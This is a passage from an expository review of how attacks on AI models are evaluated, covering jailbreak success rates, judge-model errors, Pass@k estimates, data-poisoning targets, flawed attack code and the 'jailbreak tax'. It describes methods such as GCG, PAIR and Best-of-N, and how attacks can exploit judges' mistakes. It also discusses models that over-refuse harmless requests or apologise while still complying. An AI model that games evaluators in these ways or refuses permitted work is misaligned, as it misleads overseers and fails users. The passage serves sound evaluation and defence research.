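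This may also explain why StrongREJECT did well in 2024 and badly here. Suppose an attack produces 100,000 answers, of which 200 are harmful, and the judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%. The judge flags 180 of the harmful answers and 998 of the harmless ones. It classifies about 99% of all the answers correctly, but only 15% of those it flags are harmful.

The study also does not measure how many successful attacks the screening judge missed, because nobody labelled the answers that judge rejected. It is still good evidence that judges can inflate success rates.

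One of several proposed remedies is to multiply the observed attack success rate (ASR) by the judge's precision, the share of flagged answers that are really harmful. In one comparison, this correction moved Best-of-N from the most effective attack to the least effective. But the correction can only lower the ASR, because it ignores successes the judge missed. It can also lower the ASR too far when the judge has flagged several answers to the same request, since the attack succeeds if any one of them is harmful.

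Another remedy is to collect several flagged answers per request instead of stopping at the first. If each had a 20% chance of being harmful, independently of the others, it would take 11 answers to be over 90% sure that at least one was. But a judge may make the same mistake on every answer to a request, so it could take many more.

The researchers also released two datasets. ReliableBench keeps only the 41 requests on which the judges did best, which raises their average accuracy to 70%. Part of this gain is automatic, since the researchers chose the requests by accuracy. The selection may also leave out subtle kinds of harm that matter in practice. JudgeStressTest is meant for testing new judges and contains 971 answers that at most one of the four judges classified correctly.

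### Attacks and defences that benefit from the judge's mistakes

An attack can score well by producing harmless answers that the judge wrongly flags as harmful, and making many attempts can be enough to do this. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers and an attack gets 100 harmless answers to the same request, the chance of at least one false alarm is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or 63%, assuming the errors are independent. Beyer and colleagues therefore want researchers to allow for false alarms when an attack makes many attempts, and to check its successes by hand where they can.

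Other attacks use a judge's score to guide their search, as the modified version of GCG does. The search favours answers that the judge scores highly, including some that it scores highly by mistake. If the same judge also decides the final result, those mistakes count as successes.

Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge a related problem in their own study, where the same language model wrote the persuasion prompts and applied StrongREJECT's criteria. This overlap may have inflated persuasion's average success rate, which was the highest of any attack under that judge. Under the trained classifier, persuasion's rate was only 6.7%, but the science-fiction attack's was zero, so the classifier may have missed real successes.

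Defences can benefit in a similar way if their output filters resemble the judge, as Rando and colleagues warn. Suppose an attack gets 1,000 answers from a model, of which 200 are harmful, and the judge flags 90% of harmful answers and no harmless ones. If a developer uses the same judge as a filter, it blocks 180 answers and the judge misses all 20 harmful ones that get through, so the measured ASR is 0%. If another developer uses an equally good filter whose mistakes are unrelated to the judge's, 20 harmful answers still get through, but the judge flags 18 of them, so the measured ASR is 1.8%. The true rate is 2% in both cases.

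An adaptive attacker would widen the gap by searching for harmful answers that the filter misses. In the first case, the judge would miss all of these answers too, so the measured ASR would stay at zero no matter how many the attacker found.

A defence might also change the tone of a model's answers. *A Coin Flip for Safety* cites research in which adding an apology to the start of an answer shifted judges' preferences by up to 98%. Judges could therefore rate a model as safer because it learned to apologise before complying, even if its answers were no less harmful.

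Using a different judge for the final score helps only if its mistakes differ from the filter's, and the four judges in *A Coin Flip for Safety* often failed on the same answers. People should therefore read some of the answers that both the filter and the judge passed. Beyer and colleagues suggest checking about 100 answers by hand for each new attack or defence and reporting results from more than one judge.

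Checking a judge on a hundred answers is enough to notice that it has stopped working, but not to measure a small ASR accurately. If a judge correctly labels 90 of 100 failed attacks, its true specificity could easily be 84% or 96%. For a defence with a true ASR of 5%, that uncertainty alone moves the observed ASR by almost 6 percentage points in either direction.

### Whether the defended model is still useful

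A model that refuses every request would get a perfect score on any test that measures only attacks, and partial refusal can distort results in the same way. Suppose 40% of single jailbreak attempts succeed against a model. If the developer makes it refuse half of all requests at random, the attack success rate falls to 20%, even though the model is no better at recognising attacks. To show that a defence does better than random refusal, its developers have to demonstrate that it blocks a larger share of attacks than of harmless requests.

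Many papers on defences report only tests of general ability, such as exam questions. These tests can miss over-refusal, which means refusing harmless requests, because few exam questions sound dangerous. A model that refuses anything containing the word "kill" could pass them and still frustrate users. Beyer and colleagues want every paper on a defence to include a test of over-refusal.

XSTest, a widely used test of whether models refuse harmless requests, contains questions that sound violent, such as how to stab a balloon so that it pops. The requests in such a test must leave no doubt about what the model should do. Beyer and colleagues criticise another collection for including a request for an email that resembles a phishing attempt, supposedly so that the user can learn the warning signs. Some developers want their models to refuse this, so a refusal isn't clearly a mistake.

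Research from 2025 found that the best over-refusal tests were small and that researchers seldom used them. The compute required is a poor reason to skip these tests, because each question needs only one answer from the model, whereas some attacks need hundreds of thousands of computations per prompt.

Measuring each defence's ASR and refusal rate at only one setting may still not show which defence is better. Many filters have an adjustable threshold, and a stricter setting blocks more attacks but also more harmless requests. If one filter has an ASR of 5% and refuses 10% of harmless requests, while another has an ASR of 8% and refuses 3%, either could be better at distinguishing attacks from harmless requests. Testers can find out which is better by adjusting both filters to refuse the same share of harmless requests and then comparing their ASRs.

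Testers can measure how many ordinary tasks an agent still completes with a defence in place. PIGuard, the filter that did best on Gemini 2.5 Pro in the tests by Nasr and colleagues, reduced the agent's useful work by almost half but reduced successful adaptive attacks by less than a third. The comparison is a little unfair to PIGuard, because the attacker could make many attempts and the agent could not do the same on its ordinary tasks, but the attack success rate alone would not have shown most of the loss in useful work.

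## What an attack success rate averages over

Even when a judge labels every answer correctly, the attack success rate (ASR) depends on how many attempts testers allow, which prompts or targets they use and, for poisoning, how many models they train. Each of these choices can change the ASR by tens of percentage points.

### Several attempts at the same prompt

Jailbreak papers usually calculate the ASR over harmful requests rather than single attempts, but Chouldechova and colleagues point out that they differ in how many attempts they allow per request. If one success in $k$ attempts is enough, the result is called Pass@k. When the attempts are independent and each has the same chance $p$ of success,

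$$\text{Pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k.$$

The term $(1-p)^k$ is the chance that all $k$ attempts fail. With a 1% chance of success per attempt, 32 attempts all fail 72.5% of the time, so Pass@32 is 27.5%.

The formula holds for a single prompt, or for a set of equally difficult ones. If an attack always works on 10 of 1,000 prompts and never on the rest, the ASR with one attempt per prompt is also 1%, but 32 attempts per prompt succeed only on the same 10, so Pass@32 stays at 1%. A single-attempt ASR of 1% can therefore correspond to any Pass@32 from 1% to 27.5%, depending on how much the prompts differ in difficulty.

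Real prompts usually fall between these extremes. When Nguyen and colleagues tried the science-fiction attack on the small model Vicuna, it succeeded on 32% of requests with one answer each and on 66% with five. If all the requests had been equally difficult, it would have succeeded on about 85% with five answers.

The number of attempts can also change which attack looks better. In the same experiment, an attack that repeatedly rewords the request had an ASR of 64% when it ran five separate searches of up to five rounds, but only 16% with one search. The rewording attack led by 32 percentage points under the original settings and trailed by 50 under the new ones. The researchers ran the experiment once, on 50 requests, so the exact gaps are uncertain.

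Chouldechova and colleagues found a similar mismatch in a paper that reported an ASR of 89% for its own attack, which only varies the model's sampling settings, against 31% for GCG. The paper concluded that its attack was more effective, but it had sampled 392 answers per prompt for that attack, eight from each of 49 settings, and one for GCG.

They repeated the sampling attack on two Llama 2 models with 49 answers per setting. The ASR for a single answer stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures (temperature controls how randomly a model picks its words), but the share of prompts with at least one success in 49 answers rose with temperature. At higher temperatures, the attack gained a small chance of success on many prompts where it had almost never worked, and became less likely to succeed on others. The average hardly changed, but the successes were spread over more prompts, so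 repeated attempts succeeded at least once on more of them.

Testers need to compare a jailbreak with the plain request, repeated equally often, to show that the jailbreak adds anything. Chouldechova and colleagues sampled 50 answers to each of 160 unaltered requests from Llama 2 7B at a high temperature and got an ASR of 83%. In an earlier study of 17 jailbreaks on the same model, which used a different judge, the best had an ASR of 88% and most were below 60%. Many of the 160 requests were mild, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps, which probably raised the ASR. Nguyen and colleagues used more clearly harmful requests. None of their 50 plain requests worked on Llama 2 at the first attempt. With 100 attempts each, half worked according to a judge using StrongREJECT's criteria, and about 42% according to an informal check by hand.

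### Estimating success at budgets nobody tested

If a tester makes $n$ attempts at a prompt and $c$ of them succeed, an unbiased estimate of Pass@k for any $k$ up to $n$ is

$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

The chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds can be estimated as the share of all possible groups of $k$ recorded attempts that contain at least one success. With one success in 100 attempts, the estimate for 32 attempts is 32%. The simpler formula $1-(1-p)^k$, with the observed 1% as $p$, gives 27.5%, and its estimates are too low on average.

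Attackers may make far more attempts than testers can run, and the unbiased estimate can't be used for more than the $n$ attempts tested on each prompt. The simpler formula can, but if all 100 test attempts on a prompt fail, it estimates that no number of further attempts would succeed. If the true chance of success were 0.1% per attempt, 1,000 attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

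Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, measured the size of this error with three attacks, two models and two judges on 159 requests. They used 100 attempts per request to predict the ASR at 1,000. The simple formula missed by 12.04 percentage points on average and never overestimated the ASR. Their own method missed by 1.66 points. It assumes that the chances of success across requests follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, and predicts

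$$\text{ASR}(N) \approx 1 - \big(1 - \text{ASR}(n)\big)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

The researchers estimate $\alpha$ from the data. $\alpha$ is small when many requests have a chance of success close to zero. For example, if an attack breaks 60% of requests within 100 attempts and $\alpha$ is 0.4, the 40% still unbroken shrink to about 16% by 1,000 attempts, for an ASR of about 84%.

*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) explains why the share of unbroken prompts often falls this slowly. For any one prompt, the chance that all attempts fail shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts. But easy prompts break early, so the remaining prompts are increasingly the hard ones. Llama 3 8B was an exception because attackers broke every prompt within the budget and there was no group of very hard prompts to slow the decline.

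Feng and colleagues' data also include a case where the ranking of two attacks changed with the number of attempts per request. With one attempt against GPT-4.1 mini, a model trained to write jailbreaks did better than an attack that randomly alters letters. By 15 attempts the random attack was ahead, and at 1,000 its ASR was 92.6%, compared with 75.2% for the trained model.

Predictions like these depend on an assumption about the prompts that have not yet broken. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) reports that a single Beta curve did not fit its data, because some prompts broke on almost every attempt and many others never broke in 100 attempts. After 100 failed attempts on a prompt, nobody can tell whether it would break on the thousandth or never.

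### Which number of attempts fits which attacker

Pass@k is a suitable measure when the attacker wants one harmful answer, can keep trying and will recognise success. If the attacker has a copy of the model's parameters, nobody can limit the attempts, so the tester should make $k$ as large as is practical. If a company suspends accounts after five suspicious requests, Pass@5 is more relevant, at least for an attacker who can't easily open new accounts.

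The single-attempt ASR is a suitable measure when an attacker gets one chance per victim. Suppose someone sends an injection to 10,000 users of an email assistant, with an ASR of 1%. About 100 of them will fall victim, whether every user has a 1% risk or 1% of users are certain to fall victim. But if the attacker sends 32 messages to each user, there will be about 2,750 victims if each message has a 1% chance of working on any user, and still only 100 if just 1% of users are vulnerable.

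### Easy and hard targets for poisoning

Some poisoning attacks aim to make a model mislabel one particular image. Researchers usually test them on random targets and report the average success rate. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked at the variation this average hides. They took 100 pictures of planes from CIFAR-10's test set and ran 900 attacks, one for each picture and each of the nine wrong labels. For each attack, they poisoned 1% of the training images with barely visible changes and trained eight models from different random starting points, or seeds.

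The average attack success rate was 78.94%, but 58.67% of the attacks worked on all eight models and 17.44% worked on three or fewer. Chance alone cannot explain this spread. If every attack had a 79% chance of working on each model, only about 15% would have worked on all eight, and about 1% on three or fewer.

Eight models are still too few to measure a single attack precisely. An attack with a true success rate of 90% would work on all eight models 43% of the time, so some of the attacks that never failed are less reliable than they look.

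The average over seeds also means something different from the average over jailbreak attempts. A developer who trains one model gives the attacker one chance, so the average success rate over seeds is the right figure. Counting an attack as successful if it worked on any of the eight models would overstate the threat, unless the developer keeps retraining on the same poisoned data or many developers train on it.

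Xu and colleagues then tried to predict which targets are easy to poison without running any attacks. They trained 100 clean models for 40 epochs (passes through the data) and checked each model's prediction for the target once per epoch. Their main measure, ergodic prediction accuracy (EPA), is the share of these 4,000 predictions that are correct. An image that the models nearly always label correctly should be hard to poison. A related measure, the dominant prediction score, uses the most frequent prediction instead of the correct label, so it also works on unlabelled images.

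Two other measures depend on the label the attacker chooses. The first, the poisoning distance, is the size of the smallest single gradient step toward that label that makes a clean model assign it to the target. The second is a theoretical lower bound on the share of poisoned data needed to reach the parameters that step produces. For each of the ten classes, the researchers compared the wrong labels that were hardest and easiest to induce on average. Each measure put the two in the right order for eight classes.

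For pictures of planes, the average ASR was 47.28% on the 50 targets with the highest EPA and 93.83% on the 50 with the lowest. Part of this gap may not be due to poison, because clean models often mislabel images with a low EPA, sometimes with the label the attacker wants. Xu and colleagues excluded 1,135 of 9,000 combinations of target and label from a later analysis for this reason, but they describe no such exclusion for the comparison by EPA.

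Comparing the two extremes also makes EPA look more useful than it is for ordinary targets. On 200 randomly chosen planes, its correlation with the ASR was only −0.144 for the main attack, but −0.511 for another. On TinyImageNet, a dataset with 200 classes, EPA did not predict difficulty consistently. In one test, the attack succeeded on 65.6% of the targets that EPA rated hard and 25.0% of those it rated easy. The researchers attribute this to the small number of training images per class, which made the clean models' predictions unstable.

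### Should testers use the hardest targets?

Xu and colleagues recommend measuring attacks on the hardest targets, which they call a worst-case evaluation, but these targets are the worst case for the attacker. Robust accuracy instead uses the worst case for the defender, which here would mean the easiest targets. A developer who tested an undefended model only on the hardest planes would report an ASR of about 47%, even though an attacker free to choose the target could succeed about twice as often.

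Hard targets could still be useful for comparing attacks, because even a weak attack may succeed on every easy target. But they can also be too hard to show much difference. In a smaller test with another type of network, the two attacks had success rates of 9.4% and 0% on the hardest targets, but 96.9% and 3.1% on targets of medium difficulty.

Many attackers cannot choose an easy target. For example, someone who wants a malware detector to pass a particular program needs the attack to work on that program. The best measure for such attackers is the average success rate over the targets they are likely to have, and random test images may not represent those targets.

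Results on the hardest targets are therefore a poor guide to security unless attackers are confined to those targets. Xu and colleagues themselves advise defenders to protect the most vulnerable targets first. Their evidence supports reporting the whole distribution of success rates more than it supports replacing the average with the success rate on the hardest targets.

### Small test sets and small differences in set-up

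Beyer and colleagues found that most jailbreak datasets contain only 100 to 500 prompts, and that researchers often use a subset of 40 to 159, sometimes without explaining how they chose it. Using fewer prompts is understandable, since GCG's default settings require 256,000 forward passes through the model for each prompt. But to compare a new attack with earlier ones, researchers then have to re-run the earlier attacks on their own subset.

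The same attack can also give different results depending on details that papers often leave out. Beyer and colleagues ran GCG against Llama 3.1 8B in six ways, any of which a careful researcher might have chosen. The table gives the share of prompts broken at any point during the search.

| Chat template (the markers around each message) | Tokens the attack may use | Precision of the model's parameters | ASR |
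|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's | Strict filter | 16-bit | 77% |
| Hugging Face's | Strict filter | 16-bit | 85% |
| Meta's | Filter from a common GCG program | 16-bit | 78% |
| Meta's | Non-ASCII characters allowed | 16-bit | 73% |
| Meta's | Strict filter | 8-bit | 71% |
| No system message | Strict filter | 16-bit | 47% |

Beyer and colleagues report that the 8-bit model's ASR was 14% lower, but they compare it with the run that used Hugging Face's template. The difference is 6 percentage points when both runs use the same template. Removing the system message, which contains the developer's standing instructions, changed ASR by 30 points, by far the largest effect. In a separate test on Llama 2 7B, mishandling an invisible whitespace token reduced GCG's ASR by 28%. The largest of these effects are about the same size as the gaps the same researchers found between two judges.

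Testers also have to decide how to pick each token from the probabilities the model assigns. Many always take the most probable one, which makes the result repeatable. Deployed chatbots usually pick with some randomness, so a model that refuses in the test may sometimes comply in use.

### A confidence interval for 100 prompts

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends treating test questions as a random sample from a much larger set of possible questions. A confidence interval then gives a range of plausible success rates on that larger set.

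Suppose an attack succeeds on 2 of 100 prompts, with one attempt each. The usual 95% interval is the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. The standard error is $\sqrt{0.02 \times 0.98/100}$, or 1.4 percentage points, so the interval runs from −0.7% to 4.7%. A success rate can't be negative, and the upper end is too low. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, warn that such intervals are usually much too narrow for tests with fewer than a few hundred items.

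The Wilson interval works better on small samples. With $\hat p$ as the observed rate, $n$ as the number of prompts and $z = 1.96$, it is

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}.$$

If 2 of 100 attacks succeed, the 95% Wilson interval for the success rate is 0.6% to 7.0%, so the defence could plausibly let through three times as many attacks as the measured 2%. Even if none of the 100 succeed, the interval extends to 3.7%.

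Suppose one attack breaks 20 of 100 prompts and another breaks 30. The Wilson intervals are 13% to 29% and 22% to 40%. If the attacks used different prompts, a gap of this size could easily be due to chance. If they used the same prompts, comparing the results prompt by prompt gives more information. The second attack might have broken all 20 prompts that the first broke, plus ten more. Two equally good attacks would produce such a one-sided result about 0.2% of the time. If the attacks had only ten successes in common, the second would have broken 20 prompts that the first didn't, and the first would have broken ten that the second didn't. Two equally good attacks would produce a split at least that uneven about 10% of the time.

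These calculations assume that the prompts are independent. If the 100 prompts were 20 groups of five near-copies that always succeed or fail together, the test would contain only 20 independent results, and the standard error would more than double. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* found that allowing for related questions could more than triple the standard error on popular tests. Running each prompt again reduces noise from randomness in the model's answers, but it does not make the prompts more representative.

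Beyer and colleagues acknowledge that small datasets are enough to detect large effects. If an attack succeeds on all 50 prompts in a test, the exact 95% confidence interval for its success rate starts at 93%, so 50 prompts are enough to show that the model is vulnerable. Small datasets are a problem when researchers claim that one attack or defence is a few percentage points better than another.

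### When two success rates can be compared

A confidence interval covers only the error from sampling prompts, so it would not show that one ASR came from 392 attempts and another from one. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to a medical trial that compares survival after two years on a new drug with survival after three years on the old one. Adding patients would make both figures more precise, but the comparison would still be unfair.

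Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for a valid comparison. The first is conceptual coherence: the two quantities that researchers want to estimate must be worth comparing. Researchers therefore have to specify what counts as success, how they combine attempts, which population of requests they care about and what the attacker may do. The second is measurement validity: the test must measure those quantities. A judge with different error rates on the two systems would violate this condition, and so would badly chosen prompts. Chouldechova and colleagues checked ten requests that another study had presented as violations of OpenAI's policy on political activities. They considered one a clear violation, seven borderline and two clearly allowed, so a high attack success rate on these requests was weak evidence about safety.

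Chouldechova and colleagues treat comparable quantities as a necessary condition for comparing attack success rates, which is slightly too strict. If an attack with one attempt per prompt succeeds on more prompts than a rival with 392, the unequal budgets strengthen the case that it is the better attack, provided the other conditions match. A mismatch is a problem when it favours the attack with the higher success rate or when nobody knows which attack it favours.

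Matching the number of answers doesn't mean two attacks use the same amount of computation either because, as Nguyen and colleagues point out, some attacks also use other models to write or score prompts. Readers can't usually correct a poor comparison, because papers seldom release the result of every attempt. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments for their case study because the logged data they had were not detailed enough.

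## How evaluations can make a defence look weaker than it is

An evaluation can measure robust accuracy below its true value only when it counts attack successes that are not real or that the threat model does not allow. A weak attack cannot cause this error, because it can only make a defence look stronger than it is. Judge models can cause it by marking failed attacks as successful. Testers have also let attacks exceed their own stated limits, accepted changes that altered the correct answer, and attacked faulty copies of a defence.

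### An attack that broke its own limit

In November 2024, researchers reported cutting the accuracy of a new image defence, Ensemble Everything Everywhere, to almost zero. The defence makes noisy copies of a picture at several resolutions and combines predictions from several layers of the network. The researchers kept to the usual limit, changing each pixel value by at most 8 on the scale from 0 to 255.

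One of the defence's inventors then found an error in the attack, described in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025). The attack ran for up to 20 rounds, and each round applied the limit to the change from the previous round's picture instead of from the original, so the total change could exceed it. Fort measured total changes of about 8, 15.8, 23.6 and 30.5 after the first four rounds, and 20 rounds could reach 160, a change that anyone can see.

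The re-testers acknowledged the mistake and published a corrected version with a second team that had tested the defence independently. This version, *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024), kept to the limit and still reduced accuracy to 11% on CIFAR-10 and 14% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 labels. AutoAttack, which the inventors had used, had reduced it only to 62% and 48%. The original test had therefore overstated robustness by at least 51 and 34 percentage points on the 100 pictures tested. It is less clear how far the near-zero result was from the truth, because 11% and 14% are only upper bounds.

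Fort reports a preliminary accuracy of more than 20% on CIFAR-100 under attacks that stay within the limit. He tested a stronger version of the defence than the one in the first re-test, so his figure doesn't contradict the 14%.

A check inside each round would not have caught the error, because each round was correct when taken alone. Zhang and colleagues now save the final pictures to disk and use a separate program to test them against the original data and defence. Only the final picture has to stay within the limit. One of their corrected attacks begins with three times the permitted change, to make promising directions easier to find, and then shrinks the change to the permitted size.

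### When the attack changes the right answer

Even a change within the limit may alter what people see in a picture, in which case the model's new label may not be a real error. Fort showed a lecture audience two pictures that his attack had altered by at most 8 per colour value, along with a short list of possible labels. The model had labelled a house as a road and the sea as a mountain, and most of the audience agreed with the model. If the pictures had come to look like a road and a mountain, the benchmark should not have counted these as successful attacks. But two hand-picked pictures and a restricted choice of labels are weak evidence that this happens often.

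The problem is much better documented for text. Some attacks replace words with supposed synonyms until a classifier changes its answer. In a film review that praised "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride", TextFooler replaced "riveting" with "baffling", "romantic" with "sappy" and "ride" with "motorbike". The classifier changed its label from positive to negative, and a human reader might well have done the same.

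Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, asked people whether the word substitutions made by two attacks preserved the meaning of the text, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The average was 3.28 for TextFooler and 2.70 for GeneticAttack, both below the 4 the researchers required. When they restricted TextFooler to closer synonyms and added a grammar checker, its success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%.

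The 80% was too high as a measure of real errors, but the 20% may be too low. Spammers may not care about grammar, so for them an attack with a grammatical mistake can still be valid. Morris and colleagues also kept TextFooler's search method, and a better search might find more changes that meet the stricter rules.

Automatic checks of meaning can also fail because the model that measures similarity can itself be fooled, as *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (2020) points out. An attack that tries many rewordings may therefore find some that this model wrongly accepts, much as a jailbreak search can exploit a judge's mistakes.

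### Attackers the defence never claimed to stop

Even an adaptive attacker has to stay within the threat model, as Athalye and colleagues point out. A tester who ignores that restriction can find real failures that are little evidence against the defence's claim. For example, someone who runs a language model on their own computer can write the first few words of the model's answer and let it continue. A user of an ordinary chat service usually can't do this, so an attack that succeeds this way doesn't show that the service is vulnerable.

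Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024) set such limits explicitly in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*. Their attacker sends one message and cannot write the start of the model's answer, remove the system message or alter the chat template. The message must also resemble real text. The researchers counted how often each pair of adjacent tokens occurs in a collection of a trillion tokens, and rejected any prompt containing an eight-token stretch that was too improbable. The threshold let through 99.9% of ordinary text.

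They tested five attacks on ten models with and without this text filter, adapting each attack to the filter. PRS searches for a string of tokens by random substitution, while PAIR uses another language model to rewrite the request. AutoDAN and BEAST are designed to produce readable prompts.

| Attack | Llama 2 7B, no filter | Llama 2 7B, with filter | Average of ten models, no filter | Average of ten models, with filter |
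|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRS | 82% | 63% | 89% | 82% |
| GCG | 36% | 24% | 28% | 24% |
| AutoDAN | 1% | 0% | 22% | 19% |
| PAIR | 4% | 2% | 13% | 13% |
| BEAST | 3% | 5% | 10% | 10% |

If a company put this filter in front of Llama 2 7B and a tester reported the unfiltered 82%, the result would overstate what these attacks could achieve by 19 percentage points. A tester who replayed the original PRS and GCG prompts would make a larger error in the opposite direction. Those prompts almost never pass the filter, so the tester would conclude that the filter stops both attacks.

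Developers can also abuse the rule that an attack must stay within the threat model. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) re-tested an image defence called Sabre. Sabre's developers said in correspondence that they had meant it to resist only the specific attacks in their paper, although that paper claimed robustness against adaptive attacks. No new attack could refute such a narrow claim, but it would be almost useless to anyone who wanted protection.

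### Faulty copies and unfair comparisons

Researchers who compare many defences often rewrite the code for each one, and a mistake in the new code can make a defence look weaker than it is. *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis* (Carlini, 2019) found that a platform for evaluating attacks and defences together had faulty implementations of both, which performed worse than existing baselines by a factor of two. A faulty defence makes robustness look too low and a faulty attack makes it look too high, so with both kinds of error in the same table, readers could not tell whether a given result was too low or too high. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) avoided this by using the defence developers' own code and trained models.

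Mistakes about older defences can also make a new one look better than it is. The Sabre paper compared its defence with incorrect baseline figures, and *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* warns that readers unfamiliar with earlier work could mistake the difference for a large improvement.

Comparisons between attacks suffer from similar problems. Cinà and colleagues name three that keep recurring in tests of attacks on classifiers.

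Researchers test attacks on different target models and measure success in different ways. Some report how many inputs an attack breaks when the size of the change is limited, and others report the typical size of the change it needs. Suppose one attack breaks 20% of pictures within a limit of 4 and 60% within a limit of 8, while another breaks 35% within 4 and 55% within 8. The second attack is stronger at 4 and the first is stronger at 8, so researchers can make either one look better by choosing which limit to report.

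Software libraries often contain reimplemented versions of attacks that nobody has checked against the original code. Cinà and colleagues scored each attack by how close it came to the best result from any attack they tested, over a range of limits. A score of 100% means no other tested attack did better at any limit. An improved version of PGD scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10 in one library and 26% in another. Cinà and colleagues attribute such gaps to details such as the number of restarts and the choice of loss.

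The remaining problem is unequal computing budgets. Some attacks restart many times or tune their own settings, which makes them appear better than attacks that used less computation. *AttackBench* (2024), the benchmark behind these scores, therefore gives every attack the same maximum number of calls to the model, counting both predictions and gradient calculations. It also keeps the best picture found at any point, whereas many libraries return the last one.

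Comparing attacks under different rules can reverse their ranking, as Morris and colleagues found with two text attacks. TextFooler's reported success rate was higher than GeneticAttack's, but TextFooler accepted much looser synonyms, with a minimum similarity of 0.5 instead of 0.75. Under the same rules, GeneticAttack's search was more successful.

Bad attack code and small budgets usually make a defence look more robust than it is, which is the danger Cinà and colleagues emphasise. These problems make a defence look too weak only when it is compared with others that faced weaker attacks.

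### Do jailbroken answers help the attacker?

Some jailbreaks only get a model to repeat harmful text from the prompt. Rando and colleagues call these attacks trivial because they give the attacker no new information. Other jailbreaks get the model to write something new, but the answer may be wrong. Testers who count every such answer as a success make the model look more dangerous than it is.

Few people can check whether instructions for a weapon would work. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, avoided this difficulty by making models refuse questions with known answers. They used 1,000 school-level maths problems, harder competition problems and 1,000 multiple-choice questions about biosecurity. They used a system message to tell some models to refuse questions on the subject, and fine-tuned others to refuse them. They then tried eight kinds of jailbreak and compared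 the answers with those of the original model, which had not been made to refuse.

The jailbreak tax is the share of the original accuracy that is lost:

$$\text{tax} = \frac{\text{original accuracy} - \text{accuracy of jailbroken answers}}{\text{original accuracy}}.$$

Refusals don't count towards the accuracy of jailbroken answers, so the tax measures the quality of the answers, not how often the attack works. Llama 3.1 70B originally solved 93.9% of the school problems. Under PAIR the tax was about 91%, so only about 8% of the answers PAIR obtained were correct. On the hardest competition problems, the model lost more than 80% of its accuracy under PAIR and more than 40% under each of two other attacks.

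Some attacks barely reduced the model's accuracy. Adding a contrary instruction to the system message restored full accuracy, which shows that teaching the model to refuse had not destroyed its ability. Fine-tuning the model to answer again preserved most of its accuracy, as did many-shot jailbreaking, which fills the prompt with examples of a model answering forbidden questions. The loss of accuracy had no clear relation to an attack's success rate, and it was not smaller in larger models.

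A model that refuses maths is artificial, so the researchers also reworded maths problems to mention bombs, drugs and similar subjects. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku refused 92.8% of these without any special training. To rule out the strange wording as a cause of wrong answers, the researchers made a matching set about unicorns and magic potions, and kept only problems whose harmless version the model could solve. PAIR and a related attack, TAP, got the model to answer more than 99% of the time, but jailbreaks reduced accuracy by up to 26%.

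These results change how one should rank attacks. Suppose one attack gets answers to 90% of requests, and 10% of those answers are correct, while another gets answers to only 20% of requests, but 90% of those answers are correct. The first has a higher attack success rate, but the second gives twice as many correct answers, 18 per 100 requests compared with 9.

These results are less reassuring about security, because an attacker can choose a jailbreak with a low tax. The size of the tax may also differ for harmful requests. PAIR rewrites the prompt, and omitting one number changes a maths problem, whereas a request for dangerous instructions may keep its meaning when loosely paraphrased. Nikolić and colleagues ran versions of PAIR and TAP that were told to leave the question unchanged, but this does not settle how well the maths results apply to harmful requests. They mention that the AgentHarm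 benchmark, which tests harmful tasks for agents, showed little loss of ability, though with only one jailbreak. They suggest that companies give researchers access to versions of their models without safety training, so that researchers can measure the tax on genuinely harmful tasks.

A correct answer may still help an attacker little if they could have found it with a web search. Measuring how much the model helps requires a comparison with people who don't have access to it, which neither a judge nor the jailbreak tax provides.

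### A lower bound from random noise

Attacks can only show that a model is no more robust than a certain level. A certificate shows that it is at least as robust as a certain level. The two results together form a bracket:

$$\text{certified accuracy} \le \text{true robust accuracy} \le \text{accuracy under the best attack found}.$$

Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model labels correctly and for which there is a proof that no permitted change to the input alters the label. All three terms must refer to the same model, inputs and threat model.

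Randomised smoothing is one way to obtain such proofs for large networks. It turns an ordinary classifier into a smoothed one, which adds random noise to many copies of the picture, labels each copy with the ordinary classifier and returns the most common label. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved the best possible guarantee of its kind for this method in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*.

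The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, in units where colour values run from 0 to 1. If the most common label has a probability of at least $p$, and $p$ is above one half, no change smaller than

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the smoothed classifier's answer. The function $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ gives the point below which a standard normal variable falls with probability $p$. For $p = 0.9$ it is about 1.28, so with σ = 0.5 the radius is 0.5 × 1.28, or about 0.64.

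The radius measures the size of a change by the ℓ2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the colour values. With a radius of 0.64, an attacker could change a single colour value by about 163 on the scale from 0 to 255, or 1,000 values by about 5 each.

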